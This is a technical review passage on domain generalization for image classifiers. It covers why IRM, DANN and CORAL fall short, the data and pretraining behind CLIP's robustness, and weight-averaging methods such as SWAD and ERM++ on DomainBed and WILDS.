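The learned selector beats ERM by 8 to 10 points, but always using undersampling or logit adjustment would have achieved 77% to 90% of that gain. Choosing separately for each task adds only the remaining 0.8 to 2.3 points. In practice, nobody knows beforehand which fixed algorithm will be best. The selector gains 3.4 to 4.5 points over the fixed algorithm that did best on its training tasks. Even a perfect choice leaves an error of 44.9% on CelebA with ResNet-18, so the five algorithms are a larger limitation than the selection.

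A simple decision tree did almost as well as the network, and its rules are readable. For severe shifts, the tree selects undersampling when there is enough data and logit adjustment when there is little. For mild shifts, it selects ERM or oversampling. The choice of method thus depends on the strength of the shift as well as its type. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* also found that a network's robustness at one degree of shift may not hold at another.

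Jiang and Teney need no target data because they assume that all groups are equally common at test time, so the imbalance of the training set measures the shift. This works for subpopulation shift with two labels and a known two-valued attribute. They have not tested the selector on WILDS, and their "covariate shift" changes how common an attribute is rather than introducing a new one. One cannot tell from the proportions of known groups how a new hospital's slides will differ from those in the training set.

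## Why do methods that seek invariant features fall short?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM), CORAL and domain-adversarial training (DANN) are designed to learn features that stay the same across source domains, yet none of them reliably beats standard training (ERM). Proofs for simple, mostly linear models show that a model can satisfy these methods' objectives and still rely on spurious features. Experiments on trained networks point to other causes. The penalties can interfere with ordinary learning, and a network's last layer can be wrong even when its features are good.

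### The objective of IRM

IRM treats a model as features $\Phi$ followed by a classifier $w$. That classifier must be the best possible one on those features in every source domain at once:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_{d} R_d(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_d(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } d$$

The problem has two levels, because checking the condition for one set of features means finding the best classifier in each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty, in a version called IRMv1:

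$$\min_f\; \sum_d \left[ R_d(f) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial s}R_d(s\cdot f)\Big|_{s=1}\right)^2\right]$$

The factor $s$ rescales the model's outputs. If a slightly larger or smaller factor would lower the loss in domain $d$, the derivative is not zero and the penalty is positive.

In Colored MNIST, a model that uses only colour should be 80% confident in one source domain and 90% confident in the other. No single confidence level is right for both, so the penalty is positive. A model that uses only shape should be 75% confident in both domains, so it can have zero penalty. A model that always outputs zero also has zero penalty, but the average loss is supposed to rule it out.

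In the original experiment, IRM reached 66.9% on the reversed domain, while ERM reached 17.1%. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out that this comparison favoured IRM. Arjovsky and colleagues had tried many random settings for IRM and picked the network whose lowest accuracy across all three domains, including the target, was highest, but they set ERM's hyperparameters arbitrarily.

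### How many source domains does IRM need?

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that invariance in the source domains carries over to new ones if there are at least $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently varied source domains, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions and $r$ the rank of the features (the number of independent directions they keep). Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, found an exact threshold for a model in which stable and spurious features follow normal distributions. The number of source domains must exceed the number of spurious dimensions. With 10 stable and 90 spurious dimensions, the first result requires 100 domains and the second requires 91. DomainBed's datasets have two to five source domains.

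A small invented example shows what goes wrong below the threshold. Suppose two spurious features have the following averages on tumour slides and the opposite averages on healthy slides, with the same noise everywhere:

| Hospital | First feature | Second feature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Source B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Target | −2 | −1 | −3 |

Neither feature alone has the same relation to the label in both source hospitals, but their sum does. The best classifier on the sum is the same in A and B, so the sum meets IRM's condition, and using it lowers the source loss. At the target hospital, the relation between the sum and the label is reversed. A third source hospital with averages of 2 and 2 would rule out the sum and every other combination of the two features.

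Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that, below the threshold, such a solution exists whenever the domains' averages are linearly independent. They also prove that it has a lower loss on the source domains than the best predictor that uses only stable features, so the optimum of IRM's objective uses spurious features. The same argument applies to several related methods, including VREx.

With nonlinear features, even many domains may not be enough. The proof constructs a model that ignores spurious features close to the source domains and uses them everywhere else. With 100 spurious dimensions and one choice of cutoff for "close", the model differs from the ideal one on about four in a million training examples, so its penalty is tiny. In a domain far enough from the sources, it behaves almost exactly like a model trained with ERM.

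These results concern the objective, assuming unlimited data from each domain. The linear threshold was checked only on simulated data, and the nonlinear proof shows that a bad solution exists but doesn't show that training a network would find it.

### A spurious solution with no penalty

The example of Kamath and colleagues has two source domains and only one spurious feature, so the number of domains is above the linear threshold for IRM. It reduces each Colored MNIST image to two bits, shape and colour. The label is +1 or −1. Shape disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every domain, while colour disagrees 20% of the time in one source domain, 25% in the other and 90% in the target. The model outputs a number, and the loss is half the squared difference between that number and the label.

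The table shows the outputs for images whose shape indicates +1. For the opposite shape, the signs are reversed.

| Predictor | Output if colour agrees with shape | Output if it disagrees | Loss, first source | Loss, second source | Loss, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the scaling condition | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

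The last predictor depends on colour more than ERM does, yet its penalty is exactly zero. When the cues agree, it outputs 0.96, which is slightly too high because the average label is 0.95 in the first source domain and 0.93 in the second. When they disagree, it outputs 0.29, which is too low because the averages are 0.38 and 0.50. Raising the scale would reduce one error and increase the other, and at a scale of 1 the two effects cancel. The original two-level objective would reject this predictor, because that objective allows the classifier to correct each output separately and the right correction differs between the domains.

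Adding more source domains does not help. For a fixed predictor, the derivative in the penalty is a linear function of colour's error rate, so if it is zero at two different rates, it is zero at every rate. Extra domains therefore do not increase the spurious predictor's penalty, and that predictor still has the lowest source loss as long as colour's error rate averages no more than about 28%.

However, the harm is limited to the loss. All three predictors base their final yes-or-no answer on shape, so each is 90% accurate in every domain. The example proves that the practical penalty differs from the intended condition, but it does not by itself explain low accuracy on benchmarks.

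Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on images with these error rates. The theory predicts that IRMv1 will do worse than ERM, but it did about as badly. The predicted failure became clearer in a network that processed shape and colour separately. On the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 had a much lower target loss than ERM. However, when the model was chosen by its training objective, it did worse on the target than always outputting zero.

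Random sampling causes another problem. Real datasets never match their underlying distributions exactly, so a stable relation looks slightly unstable. Kamath and colleagues simulated this by shifting the error rates in three source domains by at most half a percentage point. After the shift, only the predictor that always outputs zero satisfied the scaling condition exactly.

Some training runs seem to produce a model that only guesses. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that IRMv1 had a loss of 0.69, the same as a coin toss, on both source and target data in two versions of Colored MNIST. With a different optimization procedure, IRMv1's target loss on the second version fell to 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ERM. The outcome therefore depends on how researchers optimize the penalty as well as on what the penalty measures.

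### Matched features with the wrong labels

In DANN, the main network learns to predict labels while hiding the domain from a second network, the domain classifier $c$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\max_{c}\;\sum_d \Big[R_d(w\circ\Phi) - \lambda\,L_d(c\circ\Phi)\Big]$$

Here $L_d$ is the domain classifier's loss on examples from domain $d$. A gradient reversal layer sits between the features and the domain classifier. It leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and flips the sign of the gradient in the backward pass, so the same training step improves the domain classifier and makes the features harder for it to use.

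If the penalty succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution in every source domain, which forces errors when class proportions differ between domains. Suppose half the photographs from one camera show deer, but only 20% of those from another do. Any classifier using these features will label the same share $q$ of each camera's photographs as deer. It must therefore be wrong on at least $|q-0.5|$ of the first camera's photographs and $|q-0.2|$ of the second's, so the two error rates add up to at least 30% whatever $q$ is. This holds for any network, although a weak penalty will match the features only partly and so do less damage.

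Matching features across domains can fail even when class proportions are equal. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2022), Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the features can match overall while the first class in one domain lies where the second class lies in another. Labels prevent this swap between source domains, but nothing prevents it in the target domain.

Matching features separately within each class, as CDANN does, avoids both problems if the match also holds in the target. Galstyan and colleagues prove that if a model makes no source errors and its features match within each class across all domains, it makes no target errors either. Without target data, though, nobody can enforce or check that match. Matching within classes can also remove useful information. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which the mix of digits behind a label changes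 between domains, so features that capture shape well should differ too.

### Where does the error arise?

To find out what goes wrong in trained networks, Galstyan and colleagues measured four error rates:

1. the model's error on the source domains;
2. the error on new domains of the best last layer for those domains, fitted with their labels;
3. the error on new domains of one last layer fitted to source and new domains together;
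4. the model's actual error on new domains.

The first error rate is the part due to underfitting, and the increases from each error rate to the next are the other three parts. For example, if the rates are 3%, 8%, 10% and 30%, then 3 percentage points come from underfitting, 5 from features that do not separate the classes in the new domains, 2 from the lack of a last layer that suits all domains, and 20 from training the wrong last layer.

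They applied this to ERM and to methods including CORAL, DANN, IRM and Group DRO, on Camelyon17 and a version of Colored MNIST in which the colour of each digit varies by domain. They also tested ERM+HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between features and domain. Most measurements used validation domains instead of the target domain.

| Data and method | Largest part of the error |
|---|---|
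| Coloured digits, nearly all methods, including ERM | No last layer suits all domains, or training finds the wrong one |
| Coloured digits, ERM+HSIC with a penalty weight near 1 | Only the source error of 9% remains |
| Coloured digits, ERM+HSIC with a much larger weight | Underfitting |
| Camelyon17, validation hospital, the better models | Features do not separate the classes |
| Camelyon17, test hospital, early in training | Training finds the wrong last layer |

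The largest part of the shortfall depends more on the dataset, the penalty weight and the length of training than on the method. On the coloured digits, nearly all the methods made features similar across the source domains but not in the new ones. ERM+HSIC is the exception, and its success shows that matching features can work when the match extends to the new domain.

On Camelyon17, the degree to which features matched across hospitals did not correlate with the error. Features became more alike during training even under ERM, and after that their quality at the new hospitals varied widely between epochs and random seeds. The researchers say they don't know whether the matching caused the decline. Unequal class proportions cannot be the cause here, because tumour patches make up half the data at every stage.

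### Do penalties harm ordinary learning?

Underfitting was rarely the largest part in those experiments, but it may matter more on other data. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, suggest that penalties often narrow the gap between source and target performance but raise source error by more than the gap shrinks. They point to WILDS, where CORAL has a smaller gap than ERM on seven of nine datasets but a lower target score on seven of nine.

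Their remedy is to reduce the penalty only among models that already minimize the average loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \Omega(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'} R(\theta')$$

The SDG algorithm lets each update differ from ERM's by an amount that shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$ at training step $t$. The penalty therefore has the most influence early in training, and by the end the updates are almost the same as ERM's. For each parameter, SDG keeps the size of ERM's update and either keeps or reverses its direction.

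The table shows CORAL with and without this constraint, using the WILDS measures.

| Dataset | CORAL, source | CORAL+SDG, source | CORAL, target | CORAL+SDG, target | ERM, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 43.5 | 48.1 | 32.8 | 34.6 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 95.4 | 95.5 | 59.5 | 75.2 | 70.3 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 18.4 | 28.3 | 17.9 | 25.8 | 27.2 |
| FMoW | 55.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 32.8 |
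| Amazon | 55.1 | 56.6 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Py150 | 70.6 | 75.4 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 67.9 |
| PovertyMap | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

With the constraint, CORAL's target score improves on all seven datasets and exceeds ERM's on five, although the paper's text gives the number as six. The molecule dataset and Py150 fit the hypothesis well, since their source scores rise a good deal and their target scores rise too. On Camelyon17, however, the target score rises by 15.7 points and the source score by only 0.1, so something other than lower source error must be responsible.

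On the DomainBed datasets, the constraint raises average accuracy from 67.5% to 68.2% for CORAL and from 65.6% to 67.7% for VREx, compared with 66.6% for ERM. More than half of VREx's gain comes from DomainNet. The lead over ERM is less certain than the improvement over the original methods, because Sener and Koltun may have copied ERM's published scores instead of tuning it again. Their ERM scores are identical to the published ones on all seven DomainBed datasets and six of the seven from WILDS. Their method needs a separate gradient for each domain, which raises the time per epoch on Camelyon17 from 19 to 72 minutes, though they cut the number of epochs to compensate.

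Sener and Koltun acknowledge that the constraint against increasing source loss is unsuitable when doing well on the source domains conflicts with doing well on the target domain. In Colored MNIST, ignoring colour raises the lowest achievable source loss from 0.35 to 0.56, so a method that allows no increase must keep using colour.

### Are ERM's features already good enough?

Methods such as IRM may also fall short because they try to repair the wrong part of the network. Last-layer retraining works well for rare groups, and Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, ran a similar test for new domains. They trained a ResNet-50 with ERM on the source domains of DomainBed datasets, froze its features, and trained a new last layer on labelled data from both source and target domains. They then measured accuracy on other target examples.

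This improved on the best existing methods by about 10 to 15%. It usually came close to a network trained end to end on all the domains, with a gap of about 5 points on a few. Training a new last layer on the original ImageNet features, without training on the source domains, did not reliably do well. The useful features therefore came partly from ERM training on the sources, not just from the network's size.

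The test shows that the features contain the information needed for the target, but not how to find the right last layer without target labels. Two last layers can be equally accurate on the source domains but differ greatly on the target, just as two whole networks can.

DARE, proposed by the same researchers, rescales each source domain's frozen features so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then trains one last layer for all domains. A constraint keeps each domain's average features from favouring any class. For a new domain, DARE uses the average of the source rescalings. Unlike CORAL, it aligns features after the network has learned them, so training doesn't push the network to discard features that vary between domains. The table gives each method's accuracy on the target domain, averaged over each dataset's domains, with all methods using the same frozen features.

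| Last layer trained with | OfficeHome | PACS | VLCS | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 66.0 | 83.9 | 77.9 | 40.1 |
| Reweighted ERM | 67.0 | 84.0 | 78.1 | 41.9 |
| Group DRO | 67.3 | 84.1 | 78.1 | 40.2 |
| IRM | 67.0 | 84.1 | 77.6 | 42.0 |
| DARE | 69.2 | 84.9 | 77.7 | 42.4 |

When IRM trains only the last layer, as in Rosenfeld and colleagues' study, it beats ERM by 1.9 points on DomainNet, whereas in DomainBed, where it trained the whole network, it trailed ERM by 7.0. The two studies tuned their models differently, but the contrast supports the view that the penalty hurt performance while the network was learning features. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that such methods help train a better last layer. Their results suggest that the invariance penalty contributes little to this, since reweighted ERM has no such penalty and scores within half a point of IRM on every dataset.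 DARE's gains are larger on OfficeHome, but it does slightly worse than ERM on VLCS.

ERM does not always learn sufficient features, as results on Camelyon17 show. Galstyan and colleagues found that networks trained there from random weights often had features that did not separate tumour from healthy tissue at the validation hospital, so changing the last layer could not have fixed them. When they froze a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and trained only the last layer with ERM, the error at the test hospital was 7.0%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. IRM and Group DRO did slightly worse on the same frozen features, with errors of 8.1% and 7.8%. The drop from 28.7% to 7.0% may be due more to the pretraining, or to the different network, than to the freezing.

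## How much do pretraining and varied training data contribute?

Galstyan and colleagues lowered the error at Camelyon17's test hospital by about 22 points by using a frozen, pretrained network. That is twice the largest gap between training algorithms in WILDS's results on this dataset. Other studies confirm that accuracy on new domains depends heavily on the data a network was trained on. But when a network is pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images, those images may already include examples from the target domain.

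### Does pretraining count as a method?

*A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* reports progress over ERM, contrary to Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's conclusion. The researchers trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods on six image datasets. For each dataset, they chose a label and one other attribute, such as an object's shape and its colour. They picked training images in which the attribute was correlated with the label, had some rare values or lacked some values altogether. In the test images, all combinations of label and attribute were equally common.

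No method was best in every setting. Pretraining on ImageNet gave the most consistent gains when attribute values were rare, and pretraining and standard augmentation did best when values were missing. Under spurious correlation, the best method was CycleGAN, a network that learns to change one attribute of an image and keep the rest, such as turning a red square blue.

The disagreement between *A Fine-Grained Analysis* and DomainBed is mostly about what counts as a method. DomainBed gave every algorithm, including ERM, a pretrained network and augmented images on its five datasets of larger images. *A Fine-Grained Analysis* compares its methods with a ResNet that has neither, so pretraining and augmentation appear as improvements over the baseline. The two studies reached similar conclusions about the algorithms they both tested (IRM, CORAL, Mixup, DANN and SagNet). These algorithms brought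 limited gains and were rarely much better than simple augmentation. DANN did best among them and sometimes helped when attribute values were rare or missing.

The large gains from pretraining come mainly from datasets of simple images. It worked best on four of the six datasets, which show basic shapes, toys or similar objects. On Camelyon17, augmentation or DANN did better than pretraining when the target was a new hospital. On iWildCam, a vision transformer (ViT) or a plain fully connected network did best.

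Augmentation also has to suit the task. Random colour changes were essential on two of the simple datasets but lowered accuracy on Camelyon17. In earlier work, augmentation designed for tissue stains had helped on that dataset. With small training sets, hand-designed augmentation did poorly, while pretraining and CycleGAN still helped.

### Which pretrained network?

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness From the Perspective of Pre-Training*, point out that *A Fine-Grained Analysis* evaluated only one pretrained network, a ResNet-50. They trained 1,330 models to compare seven pretrained networks on five datasets. Their five training methods were Group DRO, CORAL and three versions of ERM with different augmentation. One version used mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and another used a form of mixup that accounts for groups.

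The table shows how much the choice of network and the choice of method mattered on three of the datasets. The network scores are averages over the five methods, and the method scores are averages over the seven networks.

| Dataset | Measure | Worst and best network | Worst and best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy | 81.7 and 89.5 | 82.4 and 88.0 |
| FMoW | Worst-region accuracy | 35.3 and 39.3 | 36.6 and 37.7 |
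| Camelyon17 | Accuracy at the new hospital | 82.2 and 94.3 | 90.3 and 91.4 |

The network mattered more than the method on all three datasets, and several times more on FMoW and Camelyon17. Much of the spread on Camelyon17 comes from one weak network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on the usual 1.3 million labelled ImageNet images. Without it, the lowest network average is 90.5%. *A Fine-Grained Analysis* used a similar network, which may be why it found so little benefit from pretraining on Camelyon17. CORAL's average on that dataset is doubtful because three of its seven results are identical to mixup's, including the standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

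The seven networks differ in architecture as well as pretraining, but some comparisons keep the architecture fixed. When the pretraining set grew from 1.3 million to 14.2 million labelled images, the ViT gained 7.8 points on Waterbirds, 3.7 on FMoW and 0.8 on Camelyon17. ResNet-50 gained 2.3, 2.1 and 9.5 points on the same datasets. The larger set also has about 20 times as many classes, so the number of images may not be the only cause.

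The type of pretraining matters too. MAE, a ViT pretrained without labels by filling in hidden parts of the 1.3 million images, was the best network on FMoW and Camelyon17 but came second to last on Waterbirds. The choice of algorithm still mattered on Waterbirds, where Group DRO beat all three versions of ERM with six of the seven networks.

Augmentation can also have a large effect without any change to ERM's objective. With the default network for Camelyon17, Liu and colleagues list accuracies of 70.8% for ERM without augmentation, 82.0% with ordinary augmentation and 91.8% with mixup. Mixup also reduced the standard deviation between runs from 7.2 to 0.7 points.

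### What made CLIP robust?

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million web images with their captions. To classify an image, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest match. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 points of accuracy when tested on ImageNetV2, while CLIP loses about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five possible reasons for CLIP's high effective robustness.

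| Possible cause | Evidence | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Earlier training runs on random subsets of a dataset | None |
| Captions in training | Training on the same images with captions or class labels | Little or none |
| Phrases used at test time | Over 100 experiments with different phrases and class names | No more than from mixing in random guesses |
| Contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together | Several related methods trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
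| Source of the images | Training on Flickr photographs instead of ImageNet | Large |

Fang and colleagues tested the role of captions by recovering the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one network to match these images with their text and another to predict their class labels. When accuracy on new kinds of images was plotted against accuracy on familiar ones, both networks fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the image-text network with CLIP's text encoder raised its accuracy but did not move it above the line.

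They also tried the reverse, removing almost all of the language from a dataset on which CLIP does become more robust. A network first learned from 14.8 million Flickr photographs without text. It then trained as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million photographs whose title or description named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. CLIP trained on the same collection with full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

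Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from the distribution of its training data. Captions help indirectly, because developers can use them to train on varied images without labelling each one. The experiments used much weaker models than OpenAI's, so the conclusion applies to OpenAI's models only if the same comparison holds at higher accuracy. The experiments also don't show which property of the data matters. A model might learn features from varied images that carry over to new styles, or its training set might already contain those styles.

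### Had CLIP already seen the target?

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for test images in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. They found that 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% that had them in ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION recognised about 35% of the sketches that had no close match in the collection and up to 69% of those with a duplicate. This difference could exaggerate the effect of similarity, since typical drawings may have more close matches and also be easier to recognise.

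The researchers therefore removed similar images and retrained the model:

1. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, using another CLIP network to measure similarity.
2. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one.
3. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on the remaining images.

Removing close matches to ImageNet-Sketch from CLIP's training data cut 8.3 million of about 201 million images and lowered accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with ImageNet accuracy similar to CLIP's, would score about 14% on the sketches, so close matches account for only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point advantage. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%.

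However, the procedure removes only images similar to the test images, so others in the same style remain. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, many sketches of cats stay in the training set, and the model may learn from them how sketches depict objects. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that at least 6.4% of the images left after such pruning were renditions, such as drawings, paintings and graphics.

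They tested the effect of removing the style itself. They labelled 19,000 LAION images and 12,000 test images by hand, then trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. Keeping only the images that were classified confidently left 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. The table shows the accuracy of CLIP models, each trained on 57 million images, on test sets from which the researchers had removed images of the wrong kind.

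| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million photographs replaced with renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million photographs replaced with renditions | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

A model trained without renditions is less than half as accurate on renditions as one trained on a random sample. Replacing some of its training photographs with renditions restores this accuracy and hardly affects accuracy on photographs. Every row uses the same amount of data, so the amount cannot explain the difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison between photograph-only and random samples at sizes from 4 million to 57 million images. On most rendition test sets, the photograph-only model stayed at about 40% of the random-sample model's accuracy. More data improved both models,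 but there was no sign that more photographs would close the gap.

Even 17.8% may be too high for a truly new style. The classifier that selected the photographs was right about 98% of the time on validation images, so around a million of the 57 million may not be photographs. Still, the model generalized to some extent. In another experiment, models trained on more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

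However, on test sets of photographs that were difficult or had unusual viewpoints or backgrounds, the photograph-only model had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data. Varied photographs thus seem to help with other photographs, while most of CLIP's success on drawings depends on having seen drawings. This matters little to someone who wants to classify sketches, but it makes success on sketches weak evidence that the model can handle images unlike any in its training data, such as those from a hospital's unusual scanner.

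### How much room does PACS leave?

In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a logistic regression classifier on features from frozen pretrained networks. They pooled three PACS styles for training and tested on the fourth. The table gives accuracy for some of the networks. The DINO networks learned from images without labels or captions.

| Frozen network | Sketches | Photos | Art | Cartoons | Average |
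|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 87.0 | 99.6 | 95.9 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 99.8 | 98.6 |
| DINOv2, small | 79.8 | 85.8 | 93.6 | 91.3 | 87.6 |
| DINOv2, large | 92.3 | 96.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 96.1 |
| DINOv3, large | 96.2 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 99.1 | 95.4 |

With the larger CLIP network, pooled ERM averages 98.59% on PACS, compared with 85.5% for ERM in DomainBed. A better algorithm could add at most 1.41 points, and about four fifths of the remaining error is on sketches. PromptStyler, a specialized method, also scores 98.6%, which Zhu and colleagues list as the best published result with this network. Good algorithms that use CLIP can therefore no longer differ much on PACS.

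The score is also weak evidence of how well CLIP handles unseen styles. The last layer is trained without one of the four PACS styles, but CLIP's pretraining data probably includes many examples of that style, because photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches are all common on the web.

The large DINOv3 network, though newer, has a lower average than its DINOv2 counterpart and does worst on photographs. Part of the problem with photographs seems to be the last layer, which was trained only on art, cartoons and sketches. When Zhu and colleagues gave the classifier a short description of each image's style as an extra input, accuracy on photographs rose from 92.3% to 95.8% with the same image features.

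Other benchmarks remain difficult. Zhu and colleagues trained a newer language model with ERM on the Amazon reviews from WILDS. Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers was 55.1%, compared with 54.2% for the older model on the WILDS leaderboard, a difference within the error bars. Reviewers can give different star ratings for similar text, so even a better representation of the text cannot always determine the rating.

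### Robustness lost in fine-tuning

Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained network on their own source domains, which can undo some of its robustness. Andreassen and colleagues, cited by Fang and colleagues, found that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning. The training loss rewards accuracy on the source domains but doesn't reward keeping features that are useful only in other domains.

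Fine-tuning can lower a pretrained model's effective robustness while raising its accuracy on the new domain. Suppose a pretrained model scores 80% on familiar data and 72% on a new domain, where ordinary models with the same familiar accuracy score 60%. Its effective robustness is the 12-point difference. After fine-tuning, it scores 90% on familiar data and 76% on the new domain, where ordinary models with the same familiar accuracy score 74%. Its effective robustness has fallen to 2 points, although it is 4 points more accurate on the new domain.

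Freezing the network avoids this loss, but it helps only if the network's features already suit the target. Yu and colleagues found that training only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet worked well on OfficeHome but badly on PACS sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues estimate that only about 1% of ImageNet's training images are renditions, so the network's features had little chance to adapt to drawings. With the larger CLIP network, training only a new last layer gave 95.4% accuracy on the same sketches.

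## When do specialized methods beat standard training?

Better fine-tuning can keep some of the robustness that ordinary fine-tuning loses. Several improved procedures beat ERM by roughly 2 to 5 points on DomainBed's five larger-image datasets, a larger gain than CORAL or any other method achieved in the original comparison. Most of them make almost no use of domain labels, so they look more like improved standard training than methods designed for new domains. Methods that use domain information have done well in narrower conditions, such as when the right label for the same input differs between domains.

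### How weight averaging works

Each training update uses a small batch of examples, so a network's weights keep moving even after the loss has almost stopped falling. Weight averaging takes the mean of the weights over many steps and uses it as the final network. If $\theta_t$ stands for the weights after step $t$, the average from step $t_s$ to step $t_e$ is

$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{t_e-t_s+1}\sum_{t=t_s}^{t_e}\theta_t$$

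An ensemble runs several networks on each input and averages their predictions. Weight averaging can have a similar effect but requires running only one network.

*SelfReg* (2021) describes the older procedure, which averages snapshots taken at regular intervals late in training. In *SWAD*, Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) proposed averaging the weights from every step, starting when the loss on held-out source data first stops falling. To keep out overfitted weights, the averaging ends when that loss has been 20% to 30% higher than at that point for several checks in a row.

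Cha and colleagues attribute the benefit of averaging weights to the shape of the loss. Suppose a network has a single weight, and the source loss is low when that weight is between −1 and 1. Training passes through −0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. In the target domain, the loss is low between −1.3 and 0.7. The last weight, 0.9, falls outside that range, but the average of the three, about 0.07, falls inside it. When Cha and colleagues plotted the loss on PACS, ERM's solutions lay at the edge of a flat region and the averaged weights near its centre.

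The gain is better established than this explanation. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) also looks for flat regions, and it too found flatter solutions than ERM on PACS, but its target accuracy was 85.5%, compared with 85.3% for ERM and 87.1% for SWAD. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) gives two other possible reasons why averaging helps: it acts like an ensemble, and it keeps the network closer to its pretrained weights.

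Higher accuracy on the source domains doesn't explain SWAD's gain on the target domains either. CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, reached 97.6% on the PACS source domains, almost the same as SWAD's 97.7% and a point above ERM. On the target domains, it scored 83.8%, 3.3 points below SWAD and 1.5 below ERM.

### Gains over a matched baseline

SWAD beats Cha and colleagues' own rerun of ERM on all five datasets, by 2.7 points on average. They report an average lead of 3.6 points, but that figure uses the ERM scores from the original DomainBed study, which trained for a third as long on DomainNet. Longer training alone raised ERM's accuracy on DomainNet from 40.9% to 44.0%, a larger gain than any of DomainBed's thirteen alternatives achieved on that dataset.

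The table compares SWAD with MIRO, DiWA and ERM++, all using a ResNet-50. MIRO adds a penalty that keeps the network's features informative about those of the pretrained network. DiWA averages the weights of a varied set of separately trained networks.

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, original DomainBed study | 85.5 | 77.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
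| ERM, rerun | 84.2 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 47.8 | 44.0 | 64.2 |
| MIRO | 85.4 | 79.0 | 70.5 | 50.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 |
| SWAD | 88.1 | 79.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| CORAL with SWAD | 88.3 | 78.9 | 71.3 | 51.0 | 46.8 | 67.3 |
| ERM++, usual initial weights | 88.8 | 78.7 | 72.6 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 67.6 |
| DiWA | 89.0 | 78.6 | 72.8 | 51.9 | 47.7 | 68.0 |
| MIRO with SWAD | 88.4 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 52.9 | 47.0 | 68.1 |
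| ERM++ | 89.8 | 78.0 | 74.7 | 51.2 | 50.8 | 68.9 |

ERM++ makes six changes to the usual recipe:

1. It trains until accuracy on held-out source data stops improving, lowering the learning rate along the way.
2. It then trains again for the same number of steps on all the source data, including the part held out before.
3. It starts from stronger pretrained weights.
4. It averages the weights during training.
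5. It trains the new last layer alone for a few hundred steps before it updates the rest of the network.
6. It lets the network's normalization statistics change during fine-tuning.

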